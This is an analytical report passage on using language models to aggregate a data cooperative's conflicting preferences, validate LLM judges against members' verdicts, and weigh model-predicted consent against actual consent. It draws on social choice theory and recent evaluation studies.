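The model had to choose between a left-leaning option, a right-leaning option and a compromise. It chose the compromise 24% of the time with the single author's prompt and 48% to 52% of the time with prompts from the shared collections. Reviewers from six groups rated their satisfaction on a seven-point scale, averaging 4.35 for the single author, 4.92 for the curated collection and 5.48 with the veto.

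In a log of invented incidents, the average time to fix a harmful output fell from 30.5 hours in the open collection to 5.6 hours with the veto. The log shows little about how quickly real volunteers would respond, and the rest of the evidence comes from a small pilot with one model. A compromise also isn't always better. For example, sharing half of the children's school records might be useless to the researchers and still unacceptable to the parents.

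A veto that only pauses a decision suits data sharing, because the cooperative can release records later but can't easily get them back. A permanent veto does more harm because it favours the status quo, which also affects people, such as patients whose asthma the drug firm's model would have caught early. Those patients could also claim to be among the "most affected", and giving only the parents a veto would reject that claim.

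### Showing the disagreement

For yes-or-no votes, reporting the whole distribution takes only a small table. Written opinions are harder to report. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, had GPT-4o turn 100 Americans' views on abortion into five statements, each meant to represent 20 people:

1. The model wrote candidate statements for clusters of people with similar views.
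2. It predicted how well each person would feel each statement represented them.
3. The process chose the statement that 20 people could rate most highly, judging it by the least satisfied of the 20, and assigned those people to it.
4. It repeated this for everyone who was left.

If the predictions are perfect and the statements are the best possible, the process has a mathematical guarantee: whenever 20 or more people would all give some other statement at least a certain rating, at least one of them gets a statement they rate at least that highly. The actual predictions, however, were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale.

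The researchers then showed the statements to 100 new people and matched 20 people to each statement. Of the 100, 84 felt that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", compared with 78 for five statements that GPT-4o wrote without the procedure. The matching gave people the statements they rated highest overall, which raised both figures. A difference of six people on one topic is also weak evidence that the procedure helps.

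The guarantee protects only groups that are large enough. The 12 members who object to the drug firm's profit are too few to be guaranteed one of five statements. They would be guaranteed one if the list had at least nine, because each statement would then stand for at most about 11 people.

A follow-up by Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), also called *Generative Social Choice*, limits the number of words instead of the number of statements. Each view gets space in proportion to its support, because two statements of equal length would mislead readers if nine people held one view and one person held the other. On four datasets from drug reviews and an online deliberation, their method beat four alternatives on both satisfaction and proportionality.

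If a 200-word report gave each view space in proportion to its support, the 12 objectors would get about 24 words. The two who think the free licence is a sale would get four. Proportional space makes sense for opinions, but a committee should see in full any argument that a proposal breaches the charter.

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) argue that a decision-maker can't learn from percentages alone who disagrees or why. Their system classifies online comments as toxic or not by predicting how each person who labelled the training data would judge them. The user chooses the make-up of a jury, and the system repeatedly draws jurors from these people to match it and combines their predicted judgements.

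Eighteen moderators of online communities each designed a jury. Their juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the original data implied. Using these juries changed the verdict on 14% of comments, which shows that the choice of jury matters but not that the new verdicts were better.

The same approach could show the cooperative how much the result depends on its choice of rule. On a jury of 12 with six seats for each group, X would have six supporters on average and Y would have 7.2. With eight seats for group A and four for the parents, the two proposals would tie at 7.2, and giving group A more seats than that would put X ahead. Gordon and colleagues included a search for the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. A committee that knew a decision depended on one or two seats might go back to the members before acting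 on it.

### The voting rule inside preference training

A model given no rule for combining people's conflicting views still has one from its training. Developers commonly show people two answers to a question, ask which is better, and train the model to produce answers like the preferred ones. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that under ideal conditions this ranks answers by the Borda count, a voting rule. It scores each answer by the share of people who prefer it to each alternative, averaged over the alternatives.

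In a community of 100, 51 members might rank plain approval of a proposal first, approval with conditions second and refusal last. The other 49 might rank approval with conditions first, refusal second and plain approval last.

| Verdict | Prefer it to "approve" | Prefer it to "conditions" | Prefer it to "refuse" | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| Approve on conditions | 49% | | 100% | 74.5% |
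| Refuse | 49% | 0% | | 24.5% |

The Borda count chooses conditional approval, although a majority prefers plain approval to either alternative. That seems a sensible compromise here. But suppose the three options were "approve", "refuse" and a badly worded version of "refuse" that everyone liked less than the original. The scores would be the same, and refusal would win although only 49% of members preferred it to approval. Halpern and colleagues warn that this sensitivity to similar options matters for language models, which produce many near copies of the same answer.

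Before training, many developers replace the votes on each pair of answers with the majority's choice. Training then favours the answer that wins the most head-to-head contests. In the table that answer is plain approval, so a step that looks like routine data cleaning would have changed the verdict.

Communities that only prompt a model will inherit whatever rule its developers used to combine conflicting judgments. If a federation of cooperatives trained its own model on members' comparisons, it would be choosing that rule itself, and should do so deliberately.

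### Options that members never see

A rule for settling disagreement can choose only among the verdicts that members were offered. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, found that models offer people a narrow choice. They asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between answers to everyday questions, such as requests for travel advice. The answers were written to differ on two dimensions of values, one running from traditional and religious to secular and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression.

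People's choices varied widely within every country. Nearly all of the 21 models tested, answering in English, leaned towards secular and self-expressive values. Only 41% of people's scores fell within the range the models covered. This doesn't mean the models gave a wrong answer 59% of the time. The two dimensions of values also don't measure attitudes to data.

The narrow range of answers limits what a model can learn. If all four answers are secular, a religious person still has to pick one, and the record will show a preference for a secular answer. Zhang and colleagues tested several training methods on comparisons like these and found that none of them could learn the missing preferences. Mixing answers from 21 models didn't solve the problem.

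When the researchers changed the prompt to ask one model for four responses "that represent diverse values", the share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one security-minded answer rose from 30% to 53%. They used this method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons.

The cooperative would have the same problem if it asked a model for four versions of the drug firm's contract and let members choose. All four might allow the firm to profit. The 12 objectors would have to pick one, and a model trained on the results would learn that every member accepts profit. Organisers should take the options from members' comments, include refusing the contract outright, and let people answer "none of these".

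### What no rule can do

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that, with three or more options, no rule for turning any set of individual rankings into one group ranking can meet all three of these requirements. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group must rank it higher. The group's order of two options must depend only on how members order those two. No single member may always get their way. The Borda count breaks the second requirement, which is how a badly worded refusal could change the result. Majority votes on each pair may not produce a ranking. For example, a third of members might prefer approval, then conditions, then refusal, another third conditions, refusal, approval, and the rest refusal, approval, conditions. Two-thirds would then prefer approval to conditions, two-thirds conditions to refusal, and two-thirds refusal to approval.

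*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that such cycles become almost certain as more people give feedback. That result covers preferences of any kind, and a community choosing among three verdicts would probably have cycles much less often. A yes-or-no vote avoids the problem but gives power to whoever decides which version of a proposal members vote on.

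Votes also leave out how much people care. Suppose 60 members would benefit slightly more from approving a proposal than from refusing it (0.6 versus 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), while approval would badly hurt the other 40 (0 versus 1). Approval wins by 60 votes to 40, but its average benefit is 0.36, compared with 0.70 for refusal.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this kind of loss in preference training:

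distortion = best possible average benefit ÷ average benefit from the trained model

In the example, the majority vote has a distortion of 1.9. The researchers assume that people with a weak preference often choose the option they like less, so comparisons partly reflect how strongly people feel. How often they do this depends on a number, β, which is higher when people choose more consistently. With β at 5, the 60 members would choose approval only 62% of the time, the 40 almost never would, and refusal would win.

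If each person makes one comparison and β is 5, no training method can guarantee a distortion below about 2.5, which means people could get only 40% of the possible benefit. With the most common form of preference training, the worst-case distortion grows exponentially with β, and it can be unlimited for some ways of choosing the pairs. An alternative called Nash learning, which looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a head-to-head vote, gives the best worst-case guarantee possible.

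These are worst cases, and the usual loss may be much smaller. But members who consider a proposal carefully will vote consistently even when their preference is weak, so their votes may be a poorer guide to how strongly they feel than Gölz and colleagues assume. An average can also hide a group that does badly. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) reports a proof that training on a single score for each answer can't treat groups with different preferences equitably.

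### Who counts, how much, and what to learn

Any rule for settling disagreement requires deciding whose views to count. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that if an unrepresentative group of contractors supplies the comparisons used to train a model, the model won't reflect society's preferences. Projects meant to include the public also leave people out. Huang and colleagues excluded anyone unfamiliar with generative AI, because people who didn't know the subject had given unusable answers in a pilot. In Mushkani's collection, terms relating to Indigenous and LGBTQ+ people appeared in only about 1% of prompts.

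The cooperative would have to decide whether to count the views of teenagers whose parents signed for them, relatives who appear in family histories, and patients of the clinic who aren't members but would benefit from the diagnostic model. A vote among members can't settle this fairly, since the people whose standing is in doubt would have no say in it.

How strongly members feel is just as hard to handle. *Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026) argues that a measure of consensus should give more weight to the issues that matter most in a discussion, since wide agreement on a side issue means little. A committee could ask members how much they care, but anyone who wanted more influence could exaggerate. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that give people no reason to misreport their preferences. Its main example is random dictatorship,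 which follows the wishes of one person chosen by lot, and few patients would accept that for their medical records. Asking members for reasons may work better than asking for a score, because a committee can examine a reason, such as a claim that a study would expose someone's child.

It is also unclear whether a model should learn a community's values or only its procedures. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats disagreement as permanent, so the task is to find a principled way to combine views rather than a single true preference. Huang and colleagues cite a similar argument by the philosopher Iason Gabriel, and suggest that people who disagree about principles may still accept the result of a fair process.

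A model given only the community's decision procedures would collect members' votes, apply the rule in the charter and report which side lost. It wouldn't need to infer anyone's values, but members would have to vote on every proposal, and many would soon stop. A model that learns members' values saves them that effort, but it has a built-in rule for combining those values, which members can't easily see or change.

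The cooperative could use both. A model would predict each group's support for a new proposal, and the committee would work out the result under every rule that members consider reasonable. If a renewal of the pollution study passed under all of them, the committee could handle it without a vote. Whether X ranks above Y depends on the rule, so the members would vote on those two.

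## Testing whether the judgements are faithful

The asthma cooperative can rely on a model's verdicts only if it knows how often they are wrong. It needs to test this itself rather than rely on published scores, because a model that does well on one task may do badly on another. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models as judges of other models' answers, across about 541,000 judgements. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on a set where people had marked the answer they preferred, but twentieth on a set where one answer was objectively correct.

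### Preparing the test

The first step is to choose what the judgements should be faithful to, because that determines who supplies the right answers. Careful readers can supply them for the text of the stated values, a random sample of members for members' views, and a sample that has discussed the proposals for members' considered decisions. The data committee's verdicts are the easiest to get, but members may disagree with them.

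The next test uses proposals that the model hasn't seen. It can't include a proposal if the prompt contains members' verdicts on it, because seeing such material can help the model. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) reports that models judging privacy agreed more with each other, and with the researchers' own labels, after seeing people's annotations for the same prompt.

Few communities will have 200 unseen requests, so the cooperative would have to borrow some from other organisations and invent the rest. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) recommends combining a random sample with difficult cases, and writing tests for whatever the system must never do. The cooperative might test a sale described as something else, or a university's request made on behalf of an insurer. Invented proposals are probably tidier than real ones, so the results for each should be kept separate. Anyone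 still adjusting the prompt needs to use a different set of proposals for that, which the researchers in the consent-form test did not do.

Members then judge the proposals without seeing the model's verdicts or each other's. Reading all 200 proposals is too much for one member, but 100 members could read 20 each, which gives ten verdicts per proposal. These are combined into one verdict using the rule that members chose for settling disagreement. The cooperative should also set a pass mark now, such as "the model may miss at most one refusal in ten", because people who have already paid for the system may accept any result as good enough.

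### How far people agree

Before testing the model, the cooperative should find out how much its members agree, since that limits how well any model can do. Agreement varies widely between tasks. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated models' responses, and the average correlation between two people's ratings was 0.967. In *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)* (2026), eight people answered three questions about each text to judge how precisely it revealed a private fact. On the ten texts that all eight read, two people gave the same answers to all three questions only 39.5% of the time.

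To measure agreement, the cooperative can split the ten verdicts on each proposal at random into two panels of five. Suppose each panel refuses 40 of the 200 proposals, and 30 of those refusals are the same. The panels then agree on 30 refusals and 150 acceptances, or 90% of the proposals. Some of that agreement is luck, because two panels that each accepted 80% of proposals at random would often coincide. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

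kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

By chance, the two panels would both accept 64% of proposals (0.8 × 0.8) and both refuse 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so chance agreement is 68%. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. This is a rough ceiling for the model, but a good one could score slightly higher because its verdicts will be compared with the combined verdict of all ten members, which is steadier than either half's.

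A model can agree with people almost as well as people agree with each other. In *DeepSurvey* (2026), the average kappa was 0.70 between two human experts and 0.65 between an expert and the model. But the result can depend on whether the model is compared with individuals or with their average. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?* (2025) reports that models very closely matched people's average rating of how private a text was, but matched individuals only about as well as those individuals matched each other.

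Agreement between models is not enough to show that their judgements are faithful to a community's stated values. *PDC-Bench* found that two different models agreed with each other far more than the eight people agreed among themselves, and attributes this to the models' fixed written rules.

There are formal tests of whether a model could take a person's place on a panel. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose one that needs only a modest set of examples, but everyone on the panel has to judge all of them. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes that requirement, which suits a cooperative whose members each read 20 proposals:

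1. Draw a random sample of proposals, and some of the human verdicts on each.
2. Replace one of the human verdicts on each proposal with the model's.
3. Compare how well the mixed panel agrees with how well the all-human panel does.
4. Repeat many times. The model passes if the mixed panel's agreement is not meaningfully worse.

About 100 items were often enough for this test. A model that passes agrees with members about as well as another member would, but it may still miss uses that members would refuse, because refusals may be too rare to affect overall agreement much.

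### Two hundred proposals

Suppose the community accepts 160 of the 200 proposals and refuses 40. The model's verdicts are as follows, with conditional approvals counted as acceptances.

| | Model accepts | Model refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community accepts | 154 | 6 | 160 |
| Community refuses | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 174 | 26 | 200 |

The main figures come straight from the table:

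- Accuracy is (154 + 20) ÷ 200, or 87%.
- A program that accepted everything would score 160 ÷ 200, or 80%.
- Chance agreement is (0.80 × 0.87) + (0.20 × 0.13), or 0.722.
- Kappa is (0.87 − 0.722) ÷ (1 − 0.722), or 0.53.
- The model misses 20 ÷ 40 of the refusals, or 50%.

The model agreed with the community less than the two panels agreed with each other. The gap is small in raw agreement (87% against 90%) but wider in kappa (0.53 against 0.69), and it is clearest in the refusals. The model accepted half of the proposals that the community refused, while one panel of members accepted a quarter of those that the other refused. About one in nine of the model's approvals went to a proposal the community had refused.

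The figure for missed refusals is also imprecise, because it rests on only 40 proposals. The usual approximation for a 95% interval is:

0.5 ± 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 40) = 0.5 ± 0.155

The true miss rate could therefore be anywhere from about 35% to 65%. Even a model that caught all 40 refusals could have a true miss rate as high as about 9%. More acceptances wouldn't narrow the interval, since only refusals enter the calculation. Narrowing it to ten points either way takes 96 refusals, or 480 proposals if members keep refusing one in five. Five points either way takes about 384 refusals and 1,920 proposals. The cooperative could get enough refusals from fewer proposals by adding ones that members are likely to refuse. It would then have to report the error rates for acceptances and refusals separately, because overall accuracy would no longer reflect the usual mix of requests.

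Published tests often report raw agreement first, which can hide a weak result. In *ES-MemEval* (2026), a model and human raters gave the same score to 86.7% of 30 dialogues, but a version of kappa was only 0.19, because the human raters had scored nearly everything highly. One of the studies in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) had 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.59, also because one category dominated. A data committee that approves almost every proposal would produce the same gap between agreement and kappa.

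Norman and colleagues report the gap between agreement and kappa on a much larger scale. On one benchmark, models that agreed with people about 85% of the time had a kappa of about 0.48. Norman and colleagues attribute the difference to chance agreement, but that can't be the whole explanation, because 85% agreement on three equally common answers would give a kappa of about 0.78. Their agreement figure also leaves out comparisons people called ties, while kappa apparently includes them. The advice to report kappa is still sound.

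### Swapping the documents

A model can score well without using the community's documents if its default judgements about what is acceptable match the members'. To check for this, the cooperative runs the model on the same 200 proposals three times, once with the cooperative's documents, once with none, and once with another community's.

If 170 of the 200 verdicts are the same with and without the documents, the documents changed only 30. The cooperative can look up what members decided in those 30 cases. If the documents corrected 21 verdicts and spoiled nine, the model got 174 right with them and would have got 162 right without them, or 81%, which is barely better than accepting every proposal. A split that uneven would occur by chance only about 4% of the time, so the documents probably helped, but not much.

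The 170 unchanged verdicts don't prove that the model ignored the charter, because most people would refuse a secret sale of medical records whatever their charter said. The third run matters for this reason, and it works best with borrowed documents that should lead to different verdicts, such as the charter of a patients' group that allows sales if members share the fee. Before the run, careful readers mark which verdicts should change. The insurer's purchase should become acceptable under the patients' group's charter. If the model still refuses it, the refusal probably came from training.

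Some verdicts will also change when the same prompt is run again. If eight do, only about 22 of the 30 changes are likely to be due to the documents.

Nobody seems to have published this test for a community's charter. The closest work tests safety judges, models that read a record of what an AI agent did and decide whether it broke a written policy. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, kept the records the same and changed the policy. One version was more lenient, for example replacing "must not" with "should avoid". Others were reworded, and three people checked that the meaning stayed the same.

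| Judge | Changed by a lenient policy | Changed by rewording alone | Changed on an identical run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5% | 1.1% | 6.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% | 3.5% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0% | −0.8% | 6.3% |

The middle column already subtracts the changes that occur on an identical run, which is why GPT-5.6 Sol has a negative figure. Of the 516 verdicts that changed under the lenient policy, all but one went from "unsafe" to "safe", as they should, so the policy does affect these models' verdicts.

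For every model Weng and colleagues tested, the lenient policy changed several times as many verdicts as rewording did. These figures suggest that the judges react more strongly to a change of rule than to a change of wording, although the paper concludes that they react about equally to both. The researchers also deliberately chose ambiguous cases for half of the main test set, compared with about a tenth of the collection they drew from, and verdicts on ambiguous cases presumably change more easily. But even a few percent of verdicts changing with the wording is a problem for a data committee. At Gemini's rate of 7.6%, about 15 verdicts in a set of 200 proposals would depend on how the charter was phrased.

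Smaller models may do much worse. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, reversed the criteria that Qwen2.5-7B was using to judge medical answers. Its verdict should have reversed too, but it did in only 16.8% of cases for one set of answers and 32.2% for another. Qwen2.5-7B is a small, old model, and another small model wrote the reversed criteria. Some reversals may also not have called for a new verdict. For example, an answer that never mentions a drug fails both "recommends the drug" and "advises against the drug". Still, a community that wants to keep its documents private by using a small model on its own computers should run this check first.

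### Wording, order and repeated runs

A verdict shouldn't depend on details that have nothing to do with the proposal. The cooperative can test this by changing one detail at a time, such as a clause's wording, the order of the documents or whether "approve" comes before "refuse" in the list of answers. It can then count how many more verdicts change than when it reruns the model with nothing changed.

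A charter's layout seems to affect verdicts more than its vocabulary does. In three of the five models that Weng and colleagues tested, moving the exceptions from the middle of the policy to a section at the front changed 6.4% to 9.1% of verdicts. Adding irrelevant notes, such as a version number or the name of a review committee, changed 2.5% to 10.5%, mostly to "unsafe". If the asthma charter begins with a paragraph about who approved it, the cooperative should try removing it.

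Results from one policy may not hold for another. Of the four smaller models, GPT-5.4-mini was the least affected by rewording under the first policy and the most affected under a second one. A cooperative and a tribe that use the same model would each have to test it with their own policy.

The easiest check is to ask the model for the same judgement more than once. Some answers change even at temperature 0, the least random setting. When GPT-5.4-mini labelled 200 responses twice at that setting in *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), 3.5% of one kind of label and 6% of another changed. If the verdict on the drug firm changes between runs, the committee should treat it as undecided instead of keeping the first answer or the one it prefers.

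Consistent verdicts aren't necessarily good ones, since a program that always answers "approve" is perfectly consistent. Norman and colleagues found a less obvious case in tests where the model chose between two answers, shown in both orders. A judge unaffected by order would pick the first answer half the time. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable model in the study, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1, but its choices were 19 percentage points away from an even split. Claude Opus 4.6 was within half a point. Norman and colleagues recommend running the model at least three times at temperature 0, with caching turned off so that it generates each verdict again, and including a test of order whenever repeatability is reported.

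### Confidence and hidden weak spots

A committee might let a model decide the cases where its confidence is high and pass the rest to people. That works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The cooperative can ask the model for the probability that members would accept each proposal, group the proposals by probability and compare them with the members' verdicts. If the model gave 50 proposals a 90% chance, members should have accepted about 45 of them. If they accepted only 38, the model is overconfident, and a rule such as "approve anything at 90% or above" would have approved 12 uses that members refused.

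The Brier score combines calibration and accuracy in one number, where lower is better. It is the average squared difference between the model's predicted probability that members would accept a proposal and the outcome, which is 1 if they accepted and 0 if they refused. A 90% prediction has a squared error of 0.01 if members accepted and 0.81 if they refused, so confident mistakes raise the score sharply. For the 200 proposals, a program that always answered 80% would score 0.16, and the model is useful only if it scores lower.

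There is little evidence on how well calibrated judge models are. Norman and colleagues left calibration out of their study because most companies don't reveal their models' internal probabilities. A community can still ask the model to state a probability in its answer, but should check those numbers with particular care.

Averages can also hide a weakness in one kind of case. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) had three models judge chatbots' replies to users showing signs of psychosis. The models' kappas against the human consensus ranged from 0.56 to 0.75 overall, but from 0.34 to 1.00 for single criteria.

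Suppose universities made 15 of the 40 proposals that the community refused, and companies made the other 25. The model accepts 13 of the universities' proposals and seven of the companies'. Its overall miss rate is still 50%, but the rate is 87% for universities and 28% for companies. The model evidently accepts universities' proposals too readily. The rates are rough because the groups are small, but their intervals (62% to 96% and 14% to 48%) don't overlap.

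The cooperative should make the same comparison for groups of members, for example by checking whether the verdicts match the adult patients' votes better than the parents'. It should choose the groups in advance, because anyone who tries 30 ways of dividing 40 refusals will probably find a large difference by chance.

### Whether the cited reason mattered

A model that refuses the insurer and quotes the ban on sale may not have refused because of the ban. Some systems ask for the reason only after the verdict. With the moderation prompt in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), for instance, the model decides about a post and is then asked for exact quotations from the policy. A quotation collected this way shows that the model can find a clause that fits its verdict, but not that the clause led to the verdict. Asking for the quotation first is probably better, but it proves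 little more.

A direct test is to remove the cited clause and ask again:

1. Record the verdict and the clause the model cites.
2. Delete that clause, or reverse it, and leave everything else alone.
3. Run the proposal again.
4. As a comparison, delete a clause of similar length that the model didn't cite.

If removing the cited clause often changes the verdict and removing a different clause rarely does, the stated reasons are probably the real ones. If the verdict stays the same without the cited clause, the model's new explanation needs checking. With the ban on sale removed, for example, the model might still refuse the insurer because the older consent form promises that insurers won't see the records, which is a good second reason. If it gives no new reason, or quotes the removed ban, the committee shouldn't pass its explanations on to applicants.

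### Testing simulated members

A cooperative that uses digital representatives also has to check that each one holds its member's views. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, built 1,238 simulated people from real answers to the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs. Each simulated person's prompt included a biography, a speaking style and a position on two scales, from traditional to secular and from security to self-expression. The simulated people then discussed subjects such as the retirement age in pairs, and another model judged which values they expressed.

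| Model | Expressed the assigned values at first | Changed later | Expressed them at first, without demographic details |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44% | 2% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | 4% | 68% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32% | 6% | 39% |

Most of the failures were present from the first two conversations, so a check before the first vote should find them. The cooperative could hold back a few of each member's answers and see whether the representative gives the same ones. It should probably also leave age, sex and occupation out of the prompt, though the evidence for this, in the last column, comes from only 82 simulated people, whose values were spread more evenly than the full group's.

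Representatives that argue may need extra care, because those told to be persuasive had three to five times the odds of failing to express their assigned values. The share of people with moderate values also fell, from 20% of the group at the start to between 7% and 13% at the end, mostly because they came to sound more concerned with security.

These percentages are uncertain. The scoring model's agreement with two human readers was only 0.41, on a scale similar to kappa, and the model agreed much better with one reader than the other. A conversation about the retirement age may also give a traditional person little chance to sound traditional. The simulated people had only a label for their values, such as "traditional", whereas the cooperative would have its members' own words.

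### When to test again

A passing result applies only to the model, prompt and documents tested. Chehbouni and colleagues warn that people often assume earlier studies have validated a model as a judge, and then use it for a new task without checking. Their LLJ Cards (for "LLMs as judges") are five forms with 45 questions covering the context, the criteria, the trial phase, the finished system and its evaluation. Whoever fills them in is asked whose values the criteria contain, whether the test included hard cases, whether the results are broken down, what harm a wrong result could do, and whether anyone should be measuring the thing at all. Chehbouni and colleagues don't report whether filling in the cards leads to better judgements, but a completed set would show members what the cooperative tested and the next committee how to repeat it.

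A new model version is the most obvious reason to repeat the test. Companies may update a model without notice, so the cooperative should use a fixed version if it can and rerun some of the proposals every month if it can't. Rerunning them takes little work because the members' verdicts are already on file. The committee should read every verdict that changed, since a new version with the same accuracy could correct ten of the old version's errors and make ten new ones.

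A shift in the community's views is harder to detect, because a model rerun on the old test would still match verdicts that members no longer hold. Each year, and after any event such as a data leak, a new random sample of members could judge 30 of the old proposals again. If they disagree with the earlier verdicts more than the two panels disagreed with each other, every proposal in the test needs a new verdict from members. An amendment to the charter should also prompt a retest.

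The cooperative could also collect members' verdicts during normal use, by sending each real proposal to a few members and asking for their own verdict before they learn the outcome. This would be better than asking whether they are satisfied with the data committee, because members who say yes may still disagree with many of its decisions. Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *MonitrLLM*, where 26 students reported what they wanted from their conversations with ChatGPT and how each one went. Average satisfaction was 4.19 out of 5, yet 23.1% of the tasks failed.

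Finally, applicants will learn which wording succeeds. Once a few approvals are public, every company may describe its project as "research that benefits our town", perhaps with a language model's help. The cooperative can prepare by rewriting the 20 proposals that the model correctly refused in the language of successful ones, without changing who gets the data or on what terms. If the model now accepts any of them, an applicant could win approval by changing only the wording. The cooperative should keep the test proposals private and replace some each year, or applicants could learn to pass the test as well.

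## What a model's judgement cannot do in place of consent

Suppose the asthma cooperative's model passes every test. It predicts that 900 of the 1,000 members would accept the drug firm's offer if the clinic's licence were permanent, and it is right about each of them. The cooperative then knows how those 900 people would answer if asked, but it still doesn't have permission from any of them.

Consent helps match data uses to people's wishes, and it also settles who has the final say. A model's predictions could serve the first purpose, but if the cooperative relies on them instead of asking people, whoever runs the model has the final say.

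### Consent as an act

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains the term as shorthand for consent that is informed, voluntary and given by someone capable of deciding. In medicine, a substantial intervention on a capable adult is generally wrong without such consent, even if doctors recommend it, other people would benefit and the patient agreed several times before changing her mind.

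In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, Enoch (2017) explains why "she would have agreed" seems too weak to replace actual consent. Consent is a power to change what other people may do, and a power has its effect only when someone uses it.

He describes a second difficulty. An unconscious patient would agree to a blood transfusion because she wants to go on living, but that wish seems to justify the transfusion by itself, so her imagined agreement adds nothing. Similarly, if the mother whose son has asthma would accept the pollution study because it might show which streets set off his attacks, the committee can weigh that reason directly, without a simulated "yes" from her.

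Enoch still thinks hypothetical consent can matter. He separates two things people value as autonomy. One is nonalienation, which roughly means that what happens to you fits your deepest commitments. The other is sovereignty, or having the final say. Hypothetical consent can serve nonalienation but not sovereignty. A model given the mother's objection to profit could help the cooperative avoid uses she would hate, but it would give her no more control over her son's records.

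Philosophers debate whether consent requires outward behaviour or whether a mental attitude is enough (Dougherty 2021, *Consent*). If an attitude were enough, members who privately agreed would already have consented, and an accurate model would only be detecting their consent. That might be a way round the problem when renewing a study that members know well, but it wouldn't work for the drug firm, because people can't have an attitude to a contract they have never heard of.

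Asking a member for consent gives her options that predicting her answer does not. She can ask how long the licence lasts, as members did at the two meetings. She can refuse without giving a reason, or agree now and withdraw next year. She can also bargain, but if the firm learns that the model predicts 55% support for a three-year licence, it has little reason to offer a permanent one, and the members will have lost their best chance of better terms before anyone speaks to them.

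According to the Stanford entry, a "no" to a medical intervention often counts even when the patient lacks the information or capacity to give a valid "yes". A cooperative could similarly treat a predicted "no" as a good reason to stop and ask the member, but never treat a predicted "yes" as a reason to skip asking.

### Patients who cannot be asked

The most developed debate about predicted choices concerns patients who can no longer decide for themselves. Relatives usually decide for them and are supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) cites a review in which relatives misjudged the patient's wishes in about a third of hypothetical cases. Many relatives also find the responsibility very distressing.

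Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed in 2014 to help them with a statistical predictor. It would survey many people about imaginary medical situations and use facts such as age and education to estimate what a particular patient would want. Critics objected that this treats the patient as a member of a group. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, responded with a personal version, which they call the P4:

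1. While she is well, the patient ideally gives permission to use material such as her emails, medical records and answers to questions about treatment.
2. Developers fine-tune a language model on that material.
3. If she loses the capacity to decide, her relatives and doctors ask the model what she would probably want.
4. They consider its answer along with everything else they know about her.

They illustrate the need with a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state, whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. She left no instructions, so the best anyone can do is guess what she would want.

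The P4 is still a proposal. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, report that another group has built something similar with different machine-learning methods. Its accuracy was up to 70.6%, about as good as typical estimates for relatives or slightly better. That is respectable when the alternative is a relative's guess, but at that accuracy a model would give about 294 wrong answers in a cooperative of 1,000 people.

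Funer and Hempeler accept that predictors may help when a patient has left no instructions, but rank them below anything she deliberately decided. One reason is that a written instruction records a preference she really formed. The other is the instruction's authority. They quote the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who wrote that such instructions are "performative, not merely evidentiary", meaning that a patient who writes one makes a decision as well as revealing what she wants.

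In medicine, a capable patient's present choice usually comes first, then her earlier instructions, then her presumed wishes, and finally her best interests. A predictor can only inform the judgement of her presumed wishes. The equivalent for the cooperative would be to rank a member's current answer first, then any standing instruction she has signed, then the model's prediction.

In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues that a personal predictor is never the right tool. Relatives can read the patient's own writing if it reveals what she wanted, and if it doesn't, the model will fill the gap with patterns from other people's text and still sound like her. Fine-tuning also removes context, such as whether a remark was a joke or 15 years old. Marchegiani proposes that software instead retrieve the patient's statements word for word, with the date and source of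 each, and sort them into those for and against the treatment.

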